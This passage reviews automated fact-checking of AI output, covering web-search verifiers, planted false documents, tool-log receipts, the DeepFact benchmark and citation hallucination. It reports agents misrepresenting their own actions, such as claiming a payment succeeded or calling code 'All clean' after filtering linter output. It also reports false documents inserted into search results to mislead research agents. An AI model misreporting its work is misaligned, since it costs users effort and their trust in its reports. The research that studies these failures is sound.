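Google returned no results for 114 claims. GPT-4o abstained on only 40 and judged 64 of the other 74 correctly. Yao and colleagues suspect that the prompt encouraged the model to guess "false" by introducing search results and then listing none. That guess would usually be right in this dataset, where 76% of the claims were false, but usually wrong in a mostly accurate text.

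The same problem affects the overall results. If the rates in the table applied to a text with 5 false claims in 100, GPT-4o working from memory would flag about 2 false claims and 2 true ones. With the search, it would flag between 3 and 4 false claims and about 14 true ones, so the share of correct flags would fall from 46% to 21%. The 46% is very uncertain because GPT-4o wrongly rejected only 4 of the 165 true claims from memory. A newer model with better search results would probably catch more false claims and wrongly flag fewer true ones.

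Claims from local news, such as one that a free rave in Watertown, Massachusetts, would take place at Arsenal Park, were especially difficult. Without search, GPT-4o failed to give a correct verdict with sound reasoning for 80% of them, compared with 39% of claims from national and international news. Yao and colleagues didn't report this comparison with search. Searching probably narrows the gap, but it can't close the gap if nobody has written about the event online.

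Missing pages can also make a model look less accurate on obscure subjects than it is. In the FActScore study, Wikipedia supported far fewer of ChatGPT's claims about little-known people than about well-known ones. Much of this difference must be due to real errors, but some may arise because short Wikipedia articles leave out true details.

### Very recent events

A claim about this morning's news may have no reliable source yet. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) tested their system RealTiCheck under these conditions in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*. The system searches the web for news related to a claim, uses language models to assess what it finds, and labels the claim supported if enough of the evidence agrees with it.

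Arya and colleagues compared the system's verdicts at different evidence thresholds with those of seven professional fact-checkers. Over six days, the fact-checkers checked 174 claims less than 24 hours old. At a threshold of 75%, the fact-checkers agreed with 88% of the system's "supported" verdicts. At 25%, the system balanced precision and recall better, with an F1 of 0.83 for supported claims. Its F1 reached 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous.

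These are good results for such new claims, but they measure agreement with fact-checkers who also had only the evidence available at the time. If every early report repeated the same mistake, the system and the fact-checkers could both accept a false claim.

With only two labels, supported and not supported, RealTiCheck also gives a false rumour the same label as a true story that only one reporter has picked up. An editor would want to reject the rumour but check the story again in an hour.

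More coverage doesn't guarantee a better answer. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims before and after publishing its articles about them. Several models gave misinformation both times.

Outdated pages are also a problem. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff assessed the answers to 22 of the questions and found that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in policy. A verifier that retrieves the old policy could make the same mistake and reject a correct answer about the new one. To avoid this, it would need to compare the date of each page with the date the claim refers to.

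### Sources that disagree

Suppose one page dates *Wonderwall Music* to 1968 and another to 1970. A verifier such as MiniCheck, which accepts a claim if any single document supports it, would accept both dates. VeriScore would label each date inconclusive. A majority vote would choose the date that appears on more pages, which may simply be the one that more websites have copied.

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of questions for which sources give conflicting answers. Retrieval-based models had particular trouble when the sources differed in credibility. The models did significantly better when the researchers used background information about each media outlet both to choose the evidence and to judge it.

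Arya and colleagues also found that majority voting often did worse than a chosen threshold. Filtering the evidence before counting it improved the macro F1 by 5.9% when they kept only mainstream news, 14.7% when they kept only relevant documents, and 19.1% when they applied both filters. Relevance seems to have mattered more than reputation, which fits the large share of errors that Yao and colleagues traced to irrelevant results.

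Filtering sources by reputation can cause errors that an average score may not show. A filter that admits only mainstream outlets may exclude the town newsletter that could have confirmed the location of the rave in Watertown. The filter removes some bad evidence but leaves more evidence missing. If the verifier flags every claim without a source, that missing evidence can cause many false alarms, as the false-alarm formula shows.

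People can also select the evidence in advance. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes tests in which chatbots working from memory had a macro F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning added 0.06, and built-in web search did not make the chatbots reliable, but high-quality curated evidence helped more. Curated evidence works well for rumours that keep returning, but it can't do much for a new claim because someone has to find and assess the evidence before the chatbot can use it.

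### False and planted pages

A false page can be worse than no page, because it gives the verifier a reason to accept a false claim. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how easily such pages mislead deep research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. They inserted these into the agents' search results without publishing them on the web.

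The table gives averages over two open-source agents, each tested with three language models. A report counted as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it merely mentioned it. The agents had access to several false documents in every row except the first three.

| Condition | Reports endorsing the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| No false document | 0% |
| One false document | 54.7% |
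| Five false documents | 58.3% |
| Documents styled as research papers | 61.0% |
| Documents styled as social media posts | 37.5% |
| Documents introduced before the research began | 40.5% |
| Documents introduced just before the final writing | 85.5% |

One document was enough to mislead more than half of the reports, and adding more had little further effect. Moving the documents from the top of the search results to the bottom lowered the share of misled reports only from 66.2% to 64.5%. Attributing them to a less authoritative institution lowered it from 61.0% to 46.2%. Presentation had a larger effect, with a 23.5-point gap between research papers and social media posts.

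Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web access all identified it as misleading when they examined it on its own. The same kind of document could still fool the agents in the middle of a long task.

Zhu and colleagues then had a second agent, using the same language model as the first, check each finished report claim by claim and revise it. For one of the open-source systems, this lowered the rate from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. Adding a prompt that told the first agent to verify its evidence lowered the rate to 15% with one model, but left it at 62% with another.

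One likely reason the check didn't work better is that the second agent searched the same pool of documents, where it could find the false document again and treat it as confirmation. A claim can then pass an external check without independent support, so a verifier should try to find sources the writer didn't use. Even that may fail if the new source copied the old one.

The experiment guaranteed that false documents would be available, so it can't show how often an agent would come across one on the real web. Evidence from ordinary chatbots suggests that the risk exists in practice. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, which found that chatbots spread false information twice as often as a year earlier. During that year, AI companies had given the chatbots web access and made them less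 likely to decline to answer. Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern of fewer abstentions and more errors.

### Claims that the web cannot settle

Some claims are about things that no public page records, such as what Harrison was drinking or how many emails Alice sent someone this week. The same is true of many claims by AI agents, which use tools such as browsers, email and code editors to carry out tasks. If an agent reports that it has sent a message, a web search won't show whether it did. The relevant evidence is the tool log, which records what the agent asked each tool to do and what the tool returned.

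*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked "Pay" while booking a trip and then claimed to see a dialog reading "Payment has been completed". The tool's output contained no such dialog. The agent then created real calendar events from reservation details it had never seen.

Users often complain about false reports of this kind. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% of user reports involved an agent that misrepresented its own actions, such as claiming to have updated 15 files when it had missed one. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. Most of those episodes wasted developers' effort and eroded their trust rather than causing damage, according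 to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026).

A tool log has an advantage over the web, because it can be complete. If the software records every tool call, a missing entry is good evidence that the call never happened. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, built a verifier on this principle. It works as follows:

1. The model requests a tool call, and the software that runs the agent carries it out.
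2. The software creates a receipt with the name of the tool, the number of results, some key facts and digital fingerprints of the input and output. It signs the receipt with a key that the model can't access.
3. The model writes its answer and tags each claim with a receipt and a type, such as direct tool output or inference.
4. The verifier compares each claim with its receipt.

If the model reports five emails from Alice and the receipt records three, the verifier flags the claim. If the model writes that Alice seems worried about a deadline, the verifier checks that there were emails from Alice and marks the claim as an inference. The verifier can also check a claim that a search found nothing, because the receipt records whether the tool returned an empty result.

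Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained an inserted error. It detected 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers. A simpler method, which compared the wording of each claim with the tool's output, detected 52% and wrongly flagged 18%. The receipts caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, the highest rate for any error type, and 82.3% of inferences presented as facts. If 5% of real answers contained an error and the overall rates of 91% and 4% held, slightly more than half of the flags would be correct.

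Real errors may be subtler than the ones Basu inserted, and detecting an inference partly depends on the model tagging its own claims correctly. A receipt also doesn't prove that the tool's output was correct. If a finance service returns the wrong share price, an agent that repeats it accurately will pass the check.

Agents can also claim more than a genuine log entry shows. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a linter, a program that looks for likely mistakes in code. The agent filtered the linter's output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." A receipt would confirm that the linter had run, but the verifier would still have to distinguish making no fixes from finding no errors.

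## Do these pipelines work on research reports and cited sources?

Claims in research reports are usually harder to check than the release date of *Wonderwall Music*, which a single sentence on a web page can settle. Deep research agents write reports with hundreds of claims, many of which summarize a paper's findings, compare several papers or describe the state of a field. The evidence for such a claim may be deep inside one paper or spread across several. According to *DeepFact*, even a specialist can need hours to check one difficult claim.

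The shortcut of checking each claim only against the source it cites leaves out claims with no citation, which often combine several documents. It also can't detect errors in the source itself. For example, one report stated that some researchers propose training reward models (models that predict which text people will prefer) specifically to judge long texts. It cited a paper that describes an earlier study in just those terms. The claim is false even though the cited paper supports it, because the earlier study trained no such model and used existing language models as judges.

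### Specialists checking reports in their own field

*DeepFact* first tested how well people check claims in research reports. The researchers recruited PhD students who had published in the areas they would be checking, such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions, had deep research systems answer them, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The students labelled about 40 claims per report. When selecting these claims, the researchers favoured ones that were central to the report or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful, so the error rate in this sample is probably higher than in whole reports.

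The claims included 143 with known answers, which the students couldn't tell from the rest. The researchers had altered 120 of these to make them false. For example, they changed one report's figure for resistance genes in farm soil from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The other 23 were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source.

Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly, or 60.8%. Only 23 of the claims were true, so at least 33 of the 56 mistakes were false claims that the specialists accepted. Carelessness is probably not the main reason, since the students knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

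### Audit-then-score

Researchers usually build a benchmark by having experts label the claims once and then scoring every verifier against those labels. If the labels are this unreliable, a verifier can lose points for being right. *DeepFact* therefore lets verifiers challenge the labels, in a procedure called audit-then-score:

1. A verifier judges every claim in the benchmark.
2. Wherever it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own verdict with evidence and reasoning.
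3. An auditor compares this with the case for the current label, and changes the label if the verifier's case is stronger.
4. The researchers score the verifier against the updated labels, which also become the starting point for the next verifier.

The specialists acted as auditors for three rounds. The first verifier was SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent that can send a second agent to browse websites. The other two were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own verifier.

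| Round | Verifier under audit | Claims needing expert work | Specialists' accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | about 86% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 90.9% |

The published breakdown of the first audit shows that the specialists did not simply copy the agent. SmolAgents was right about 104 of the hidden claims (73%), while the specialists were right about 115 after auditing it. On the 40 claims where only the agent had been right, the specialists adopted its answer 32 times. They switched to its wrong answer on only 4 of the 23 claims where only they had been right. The 16 claims that both had wrong stayed wrong, probably because an auditor who shares the agent's mistake sees no disagreement to resolve.

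Some of the improvement may have come simply from the specialists looking at the claims again. The study had no comparison group that rechecked its labels without an agent's help.

The whole benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work. On the test set, the original labelling took about two thirds of the time and the three audits took the rest.

### The older pipelines on the same claims

The test set contains 621 whole-sentence claims from 15 reports. The researchers used it to compare DeepFact-Eval with SAFE, VeriScore, FIRE and FactCheck-GPT, a similar claim-by-claim pipeline that also corrects errors. They also adapted GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, to check claims. All the systems used GPT-4.1 unless the table lists another model.

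In this table, precision is the share of accepted claims that are supported, and recall is the share of supported claims that the verifier accepted. The fifth column can be calculated from the three before it.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Unsupported claims rejected | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | 77% | negligible |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 67.7% | 51.2% | 61% | negligible |
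| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | 80% | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% | 59% | negligible |
| GPT Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | 22% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | 56% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | 76% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 80% | – |

SmolAgents reached 68.8% accuracy at $0.62 per claim. It is not in the table because its published precision and recall are consistent with that accuracy only if they were calculated for unsupported claims rather than supported ones.

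The accuracy figures mean little without the share of claims that are supported, which the other columns reveal. Call this share π. A verifier with recall *R* and precision *P* wrongly rejects (1 − *R*)π of all the claims and wrongly accepts *R*π(1 − *P*)/*P*. Together these make up its error rate:

1 − accuracy = π × [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*]

For SAFE, this gives 0.441 = π × 0.720, so π is 0.61. The other rows give values between 0.61 and 0.63. The published counts suggest that 59% of the claims were supported, because 120 were deliberately false and 27% of the other 501 were unsupported. Answering "supported" every time would therefore score about 60%, which matches or beats all four older pipelines.

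The older pipelines still do somewhat better than chance. If 380 of the 621 claims were supported, SAFE accepted about 154 of those and rejected about 193 of the 241 unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 60%, compared with 50% for always answering "supported". But SAFE also rejected about 226 supported claims, so more than half of its rejections were wrong.

GPT Researcher's balanced accuracy is also about 60%, even though its ordinary accuracy is 13 percentage points higher than SAFE's. It accepted almost every claim, which gives high ordinary accuracy when most claims are supported, but someone using it to find errors would miss nearly four in five of them.

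*DeepFact* attributes the older pipelines' low recall to their reliance on short search snippets, which often miss the evidence, so the pipeline defaults to "unsupported". When a snippet does back a claim, the claim is more likely to be right, so precision is fairly high, but only compared with recall. Accepting claims at random would give a precision of about 61%.

Recall may also be low because a sentence passed only if all its atomic claims did. If a pipeline accepted each true claim 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would accept a true sentence with four claims only 41% of the time. DeepFact-Eval didn't have this problem because it gives one verdict per sentence.

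### How DeepFact-Eval works

DeepFact-Eval reads documents instead of snippets, and returns to them for details:

1. It reads the whole report to work out what the claim means in context.
2. It writes up to five search queries, aimed at different parts of the relevant literature.
3. It retrieves documents through Google Search, and a cheaper model summarizes each one.
4. It writes follow-up questions for each document, to recover details that matter to the claim but are missing from the summary.
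5. If the evidence is still too thin, it searches once more. Otherwise it gives a verdict with reasons.

The researchers credit the follow-up questions for much of the agent's advantage over others, which tend to accept a source just because it is on the right topic. More searching alone didn't help GPT Researcher. With a deeper search, its cost rose to $0.28 per claim and its accuracy fell slightly, to 68.3%.

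DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim, so checking a report with 300 claims would cost about $350. Checking related claims in groups of ten cuts this to about $63. The resulting loss of accuracy, which the researchers describe as minor, is almost entirely on unsupported claims. DeepFact-Eval rejects 76% of these when it checks claims one at a time and 56% in groups of ten.

Even the full version can miss a wrong detail in a long sentence. It accepted a sentence that was correct except that it listed Natural Questions among "multi-hop" datasets, whose questions require combining several facts. Most questions in Natural Questions need only a single fact. DeepFact-Eval also accepted the false claim about reward models, because it relied on the cited paper's description of the earlier study without checking it.

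### Did the benchmark favour its own verifier?

DeepFact-Eval argued for label changes in two of the three audits, then ranked first when the researchers scored verifiers against those labels. The researchers did not use the four older pipelines or GPT Researcher to challenge labels. If a specialist accepted a wrong argument from DeepFact-Eval, the scoring would count DeepFact-Eval's error as correct and any rival's right answer as wrong.

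As precautions, the researchers didn't tell the specialists how good each agent was and warned them that both the agents' verdicts and their own could be wrong. Verifiers also couldn't change the answers to the hidden claims, and no rival beat DeepFact-Eval on those claims. This seems to be the best reply to the objection, although most of the hidden claims contained artificial errors.

The other checks are weaker. About a month later, the specialists relabelled the ordinary claims and agreed with 92.7% of their earlier decisions. But they could see all the agents' arguments as they relabelled, so a misleading argument could have persuaded them both times.

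The researchers also ran DeepFact-Eval on datasets it had not helped to label. It agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, which contains scientific claims, 82.0% in a sample from Factcheck-Bench and only 55% in a sample from ExpertQA. Specialists then rechecked 30 of the ExpertQA claims on which DeepFact-Eval and the label disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and sided with DeepFact-Eval on 28. Because the recheck covered only disagreements, it could raise DeepFact-Eval's score but not lower it.

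A rough calculation suggests that favouritism may have widened DeepFact-Eval's lead over FIRE but probably doesn't explain all of it. With both systems on the same language model, the lead is 25 points, or about 155 claims. A wrong label can shift the gap by at most two claims, one for each system, so it would take at least 78 wrong labels to create the whole lead. The test set would have about 57 wrong labels if the specialists' final error rate on the hidden claims (9.1%) applied to all of it. The 14-point lead over GPT Researcher is less secure, because 45 wrong labels could account for it in the worst case.

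For later versions, the researchers plan to use agents as the main auditors. Specialists will re-audit the benchmark once accumulated changes exceed 5% of labels, and anyone publishing a score should state the benchmark version.

### Fake references and misdescribed sources

Checking a citation means finding out whether the source exists and supports the writer's claim. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 950 conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation starts with a prepared question, and a language model then asks two follow-ups. In the first three fields, a judge checks the sources that the tested model cites. In programming, it looks for invented packages and functions. To save money, the researchers ran only 500 conversations with each model and checked at most five claims per answer in the first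 three fields.

A reference failure means the source doesn't exist or the citation gets the source's details wrong. A content failure means the source doesn't fully support the claim. For example, one answer said SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The SimpleQA paper is real, but it requires questions whose answers don't change over time.

The judge has to open the source to find content failures. It searches up to five times for each claim and typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF each time. It then selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and GPT-5-mini checks the citation and the claim against them. If this check is inconclusive, the judge passes the claim to a model that can run its own web searches.

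The table shows the results for research questions. The third column is the total minus the reference failures, so it includes only claims with sound references.

| Model | Reference failure | Sound reference, unsupported content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
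| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Web search eliminated most of the bad references. But with GPT-5.2, the share of claims that misdescribed a real source hardly changed. Fan and colleagues suggest this is partly because models often couldn't open PDFs. GPT-5.2 also cited more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, so Claude's lower failure rate may partly come from citing easier sources.

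Across all four fields, the failure rate with web search was 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Failures include statements that are only partly supported and true statements with a wrong detail in the citation, so these are not rates of false statements. The questions were deliberately hard, with half of the research questions based on papers that had only 5 to 30 citations.

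The judge is fairly reliable. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers. The judge's verdicts matched theirs on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE. The two postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of content. The judge's lead over SAFE on content is only seven or eight claims, but in about half of the cases that the judge got right and SAFE got wrong, SAFE was missing text it needed. In one, SAFE rejected a claim about the effects of leptoquarks, a hypothetical type of particle, because the snippets described the cited review only in general terms, although the full review discusses those effects.

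SAFE's 81.8% in the HalluHard test isn't comparable to its 55.9% in *DeepFact*. In the HalluHard test, SAFE judged single claims that named their source. Most models' research claims also failed that test, so a checker that leans towards "unsupported" would often be right.

The HalluHard judge can be too strict about references. It rejected a real article because the citation gave the last page as 644 instead of 645. It also rejected a real appeals court ruling because it couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers online.

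### Newer research systems

HalluHard's failure rates are out of date because it tested models released between August and December 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. The more recent *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 360 reports by nine research systems, including ones built on GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.5, as the judge, scored each report on several qualities, including evidence, which covers the quality of the sources and how well they support the report's claims.

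| Research system | Evidence score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research (GPT-6) | 86.1 |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 83.6 |
| Kimi Researcher (Kimi K3) | 76.6 |
| Claude Research (Claude Opus 5) | 69.6 |
| MiniMax Agent (MiniMax M3) | 60.9 |
| GPT Researcher (GPT-5.5) | 59.1 |
| DuMate Deep Research | 50.2 |
| Gemini Deep Research (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 46.1 |
| Qwen Deep Research (Qwen 3.8 Max) | 39.6 |

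The scores suggest that current systems still differ greatly in how well they support what they write. But the scores partly depend on comparisons between the nine systems, so a score of 86 doesn't mean that 86% of the citations were sound.

Wu and colleagues check only selected claims. When the judge model is uncertain about a fact that could change a score, a second model opens the links in that passage and checks whether they support the claim. It also checks whether the claim is true, searching further if necessary. Those searches can't change the verdict on the citation, so a true claim still counts as badly cited if its links don't support it.

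One check found a mismatched citation in a report by Gemini. The report described removing alcohol from wine with a spinning cone column, which has moving parts, but cited a study of GoLo, a different technology that has no moving parts and runs under different conditions. Because the source was real and on the right topic, a quick look at the reference list would not have exposed the error. The check lowered the report's score on one evidence criterion from 4 to 3 out of 5.

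The judge agreed with a human reader about which of two reports was better in 69 of 80 pairs, both with and without such checks. Perhaps the checks made no difference because one bad citation rarely decides which of two long reports is more useful. The judge and the reader agreed about which report had better evidence in only 58.75% of pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five qualities. Only one person judged the pairs, so it is unclear how often two people would have agreed.

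The checks also introduced errors. Some reports lost points because the second model couldn't open a source, although the judge's instructions say that a failed attempt doesn't count against a claim. HalluHard's judge counts a claim as sound if a technical problem prevents it from checking the source, so a model that cited many inaccessible pages could get a better score than it deserved.

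## How accurate are the labels that external verifiers produce?

Researchers working on introspective methods need thousands of claims already labelled true or false to train a probe, and they need labels to score any detector. Human checkers are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes, as the mislabelled benchmarks in *Verifying the Verifiers* and the specialists' 60.8% accuracy in *DeepFact* showed. Researchers therefore often use an external verifier to produce the labels. When the verifier is wrong, a probe trains on a wrong label, and a detector that judged the claim correctly loses points.

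### SAFE against human annotators

In the best-known test of a grader, Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's labels with those of the people who labelled the FActScore biographies. The Decoder reported that the labels matched for 72% of 16,011 facts. The researchers then took a random sample of 100 disagreements and looked up the answers on the open web. SAFE was right in 76 cases and the annotators in 19, and both were wrong in the other five.

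If that sample is typical, SAFE labeled at most about 93% of the facts correctly, and the annotators at most about 77%. They would reach those figures only if they were right whenever they agreed, and the comparison didn't recheck the facts on which they agreed.

The comparison was also uneven because FActScore's annotators could use only preset Wikipedia pages, while SAFE could search the web. If a true fact was missing from Wikipedia, an annotator who followed the instructions would label it unsupported and be counted as wrong when SAFE found support elsewhere. Wei and colleagues called SAFE's performance "superhuman". The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected in VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* that this might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. The test didn't include professional fact-checkers.

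Zhao and colleagues gave their annotators full access to the internet. Three people labelled each of 786 facts from generated biographies, and the researchers used the majority label. SAFE agreed with that label on 84.5% of the facts and FActScore on 70.0%. The researchers' own system, which checks Wikipedia first and searches Google only for facts that Wikipedia doesn't support, agreed on 89.3%. The 84.5% is probably a better guide to SAFE's accuracy than the 93%, although the majority label may sometimes have been wrong too.

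### Different meanings of "false"

Agreement rates don't show whether a grader flags too much or too little, which can depend on what the grader counts as an error. Suppose a dataset gives "1968" as the answer to "When did *Wonderwall Music* come out?", and a model replies "In 1968, on the Beatles' Apple label". The reply is true, but a grader that looks for support in the reference answer would find none for the record label and might flag it.

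In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had three small models each answer 300 questions from three common datasets. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, consulting outside sources when the reference answer wasn't enough, and found errors in 401. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, with strong agreement between the two.

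Seven language models then graded the same answers under two instructions. The strict instruction was to flag anything that the reference answer didn't support. The other was to flag only contradictions and false details. The table gives totals for three of the models.

| Grader | Instruction | Correct answers wrongly flagged (of 499) | Wrong answers missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Strict | 381 | 4 |
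| GPT-5.4 | Factual correctness | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | Strict | 255 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | Factual correctness | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strict | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factual correctness | 54 | 58 |

Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.4 flagged more than three quarters of the correct answers. It applied the instruction more literally than Claude did, so these flags are errors only if the benchmark is supposed to measure truth. When the researchers removed the extra details from a set of answers, the rate of wrong flags under the strict instruction fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, which confirms that true extra details caused much of the wrong flagging.

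Even with the better instruction, each of the three graders disagreed with the human labels on 12–14% of answers. These graders had a reference answer to compare against, which a grader of long biographies or medical advice doesn't have.

### A probe trained on Claude's labels

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used an external verifier both to train and to score introspective detectors. These detectors were probes meant to flag invented names, dates, citations and other entities while a model is still writing. Five open models wrote long answers to factual questions. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in the answers, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations.

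The main probes were trained on about 25,000 answers, including some short answers to trivia questions. The simplest is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations for each token and converts it to a probability. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. A stronger version adds adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained inside the model. These can change the model's activations to make hallucinations easier to detect.

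One of the baselines was semantic entropy, a sampling consistency method. It stops the answer just before an entity, samples ten continuations, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. The table shows each method's AUC on text by Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Source of the labels | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (general knowledge) | Claude with web search | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
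| HealthBench (medical questions) | Claude with web search | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | Known answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (maths problems) | Whether the final answer is correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On LongFact, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the probe with adapters caught 72% of those labelled hallucinated.

In one of two main audits of Claude's labels by Obeso and colleagues, one person searched the web for 50 randomly chosen entities without seeing the labels, and agreed with Claude on 42 of them (84%). Because the sample was small, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 92%.

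For the other audit, Obeso and colleagues had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages as conversational answers and then insert factual errors, such as wrong dates or misattributed quotations. Claude caught 729 of the 904 errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it labelled. They think Claude may do worse on real answers, because text based on Wikipedia is easy to check and natural errors are often subtler.

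The wrong flags partly reflect the prompt, which told Claude to be sceptical of highly specific or obscure claims and to choose "Insufficient Information" rather than guess. If an answer correctly named a musician who played at one session for *Wonderwall Music*, but Claude found no page about the session, the dataset would record the name as a hallucination.

### How wrong labels change an AUC

The effect of wrong labels on an AUC is easy to calculate if the labeling errors are independent of the detector's scores. This means that among true claims, those the grader wrongly flags must have the same distribution of scores as those it passes, and likewise among false claims.

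*A* is the detector's true AUC, PPV is the share of the grader's "false" labels that are right, and NPV is the share of its "true" labels that are right. The measured AUC is the chance that a claim labelled false scores higher than one labelled true. Each such pair of claims falls into one of four groups, depending on whether each label is right.

| Claim labelled false | Claim labelled true | Share of pairs | Chance that the claim labelled false scores higher |
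|---|---|---|---|
| Really false | Really true | PPV × NPV | *A* |
| Really true | Really false | (1 − PPV) × (1 − NPV) | 1 − *A* |
| Really false | Really false | PPV × (1 − NPV) | 1/2 |
| Really true | Really true | (1 − PPV) × NPV | 1/2 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

measured AUC = 1/2 + (*A* − 1/2) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

Independent errors therefore pull every detector's AUC towards 0.5 by the same proportion. They make good detectors look worse than they are, but they don't change how the detectors rank, apart from chance variation in a small test. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) derive the same result in a longer form in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) uses an equivalent formula in reverse, to recover the true AUC after people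 have randomly flipped their labels to protect privacy.

In Valjakka and colleagues' study, 51% of GPT-5.4's "false" labels and 97% of its "true" labels were correct under the strict instruction. Measured against those labels, even a perfect detector would have an AUC of only 0.74. Under the other instruction, 82% of the "false" labels and 90% of the "true" labels were correct, and a perfect detector would have a measured AUC of 0.86.

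### What the audit implies for the probe

The same formula can test whether the probe's AUC of 0.90 is plausible, although Obeso and colleagues didn't make this calculation. If Claude labels 80.6% of false entities correctly and wrongly flags 15.8% of true ones, a perfect detector would have a measured AUC of about 0.82 when half the entities are false, and 0.75 when a fifth are. The reported 0.90 would be too high in both cases.

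But this misreads the audit, because Claude gave no label to the inserted errors it missed, rather than labelling them as supported. It correctly labelled all 729 inserted errors that it did label. The AUC covers only labelled entities, so the missed errors don't lower it. Among labelled entities, the only mistakes the audit found were true entities flagged as hallucinations. NPV is therefore 1, and the limits are higher.

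| Share of labelled entities that are really false | Share of "false" labels that are right | Measured AUC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.93 |
| 40% | 81% | 0.90 |
| 30% | 73% | 0.87 |
| 20% | 61% | 0.81 |

If the errors were independent, the probe could reach its AUC of 0.90 only if at least 40% of the labelled entities were actually false, and at 40% it would have to be nearly perfect. That rate seems high for a 70-billion-parameter model answering general questions, although the prompts did ask for as many specific details as possible. At a rate of 20%, the formula gives the probe a true AUC of 1.16, which is impossible because AUC cannot exceed 1.

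If the real rate is well below 40%, there are two likely explanations. One is that Claude labels real answers more accurately than the audit suggests, perhaps because real hallucinations are more blatant than the inserted errors or because rewriting the Wikipedia passages damaged some true details. The other is that Claude's errors and the probe's aren't independent, and the probe gives high scores to the same true entities that Claude wrongly flags.

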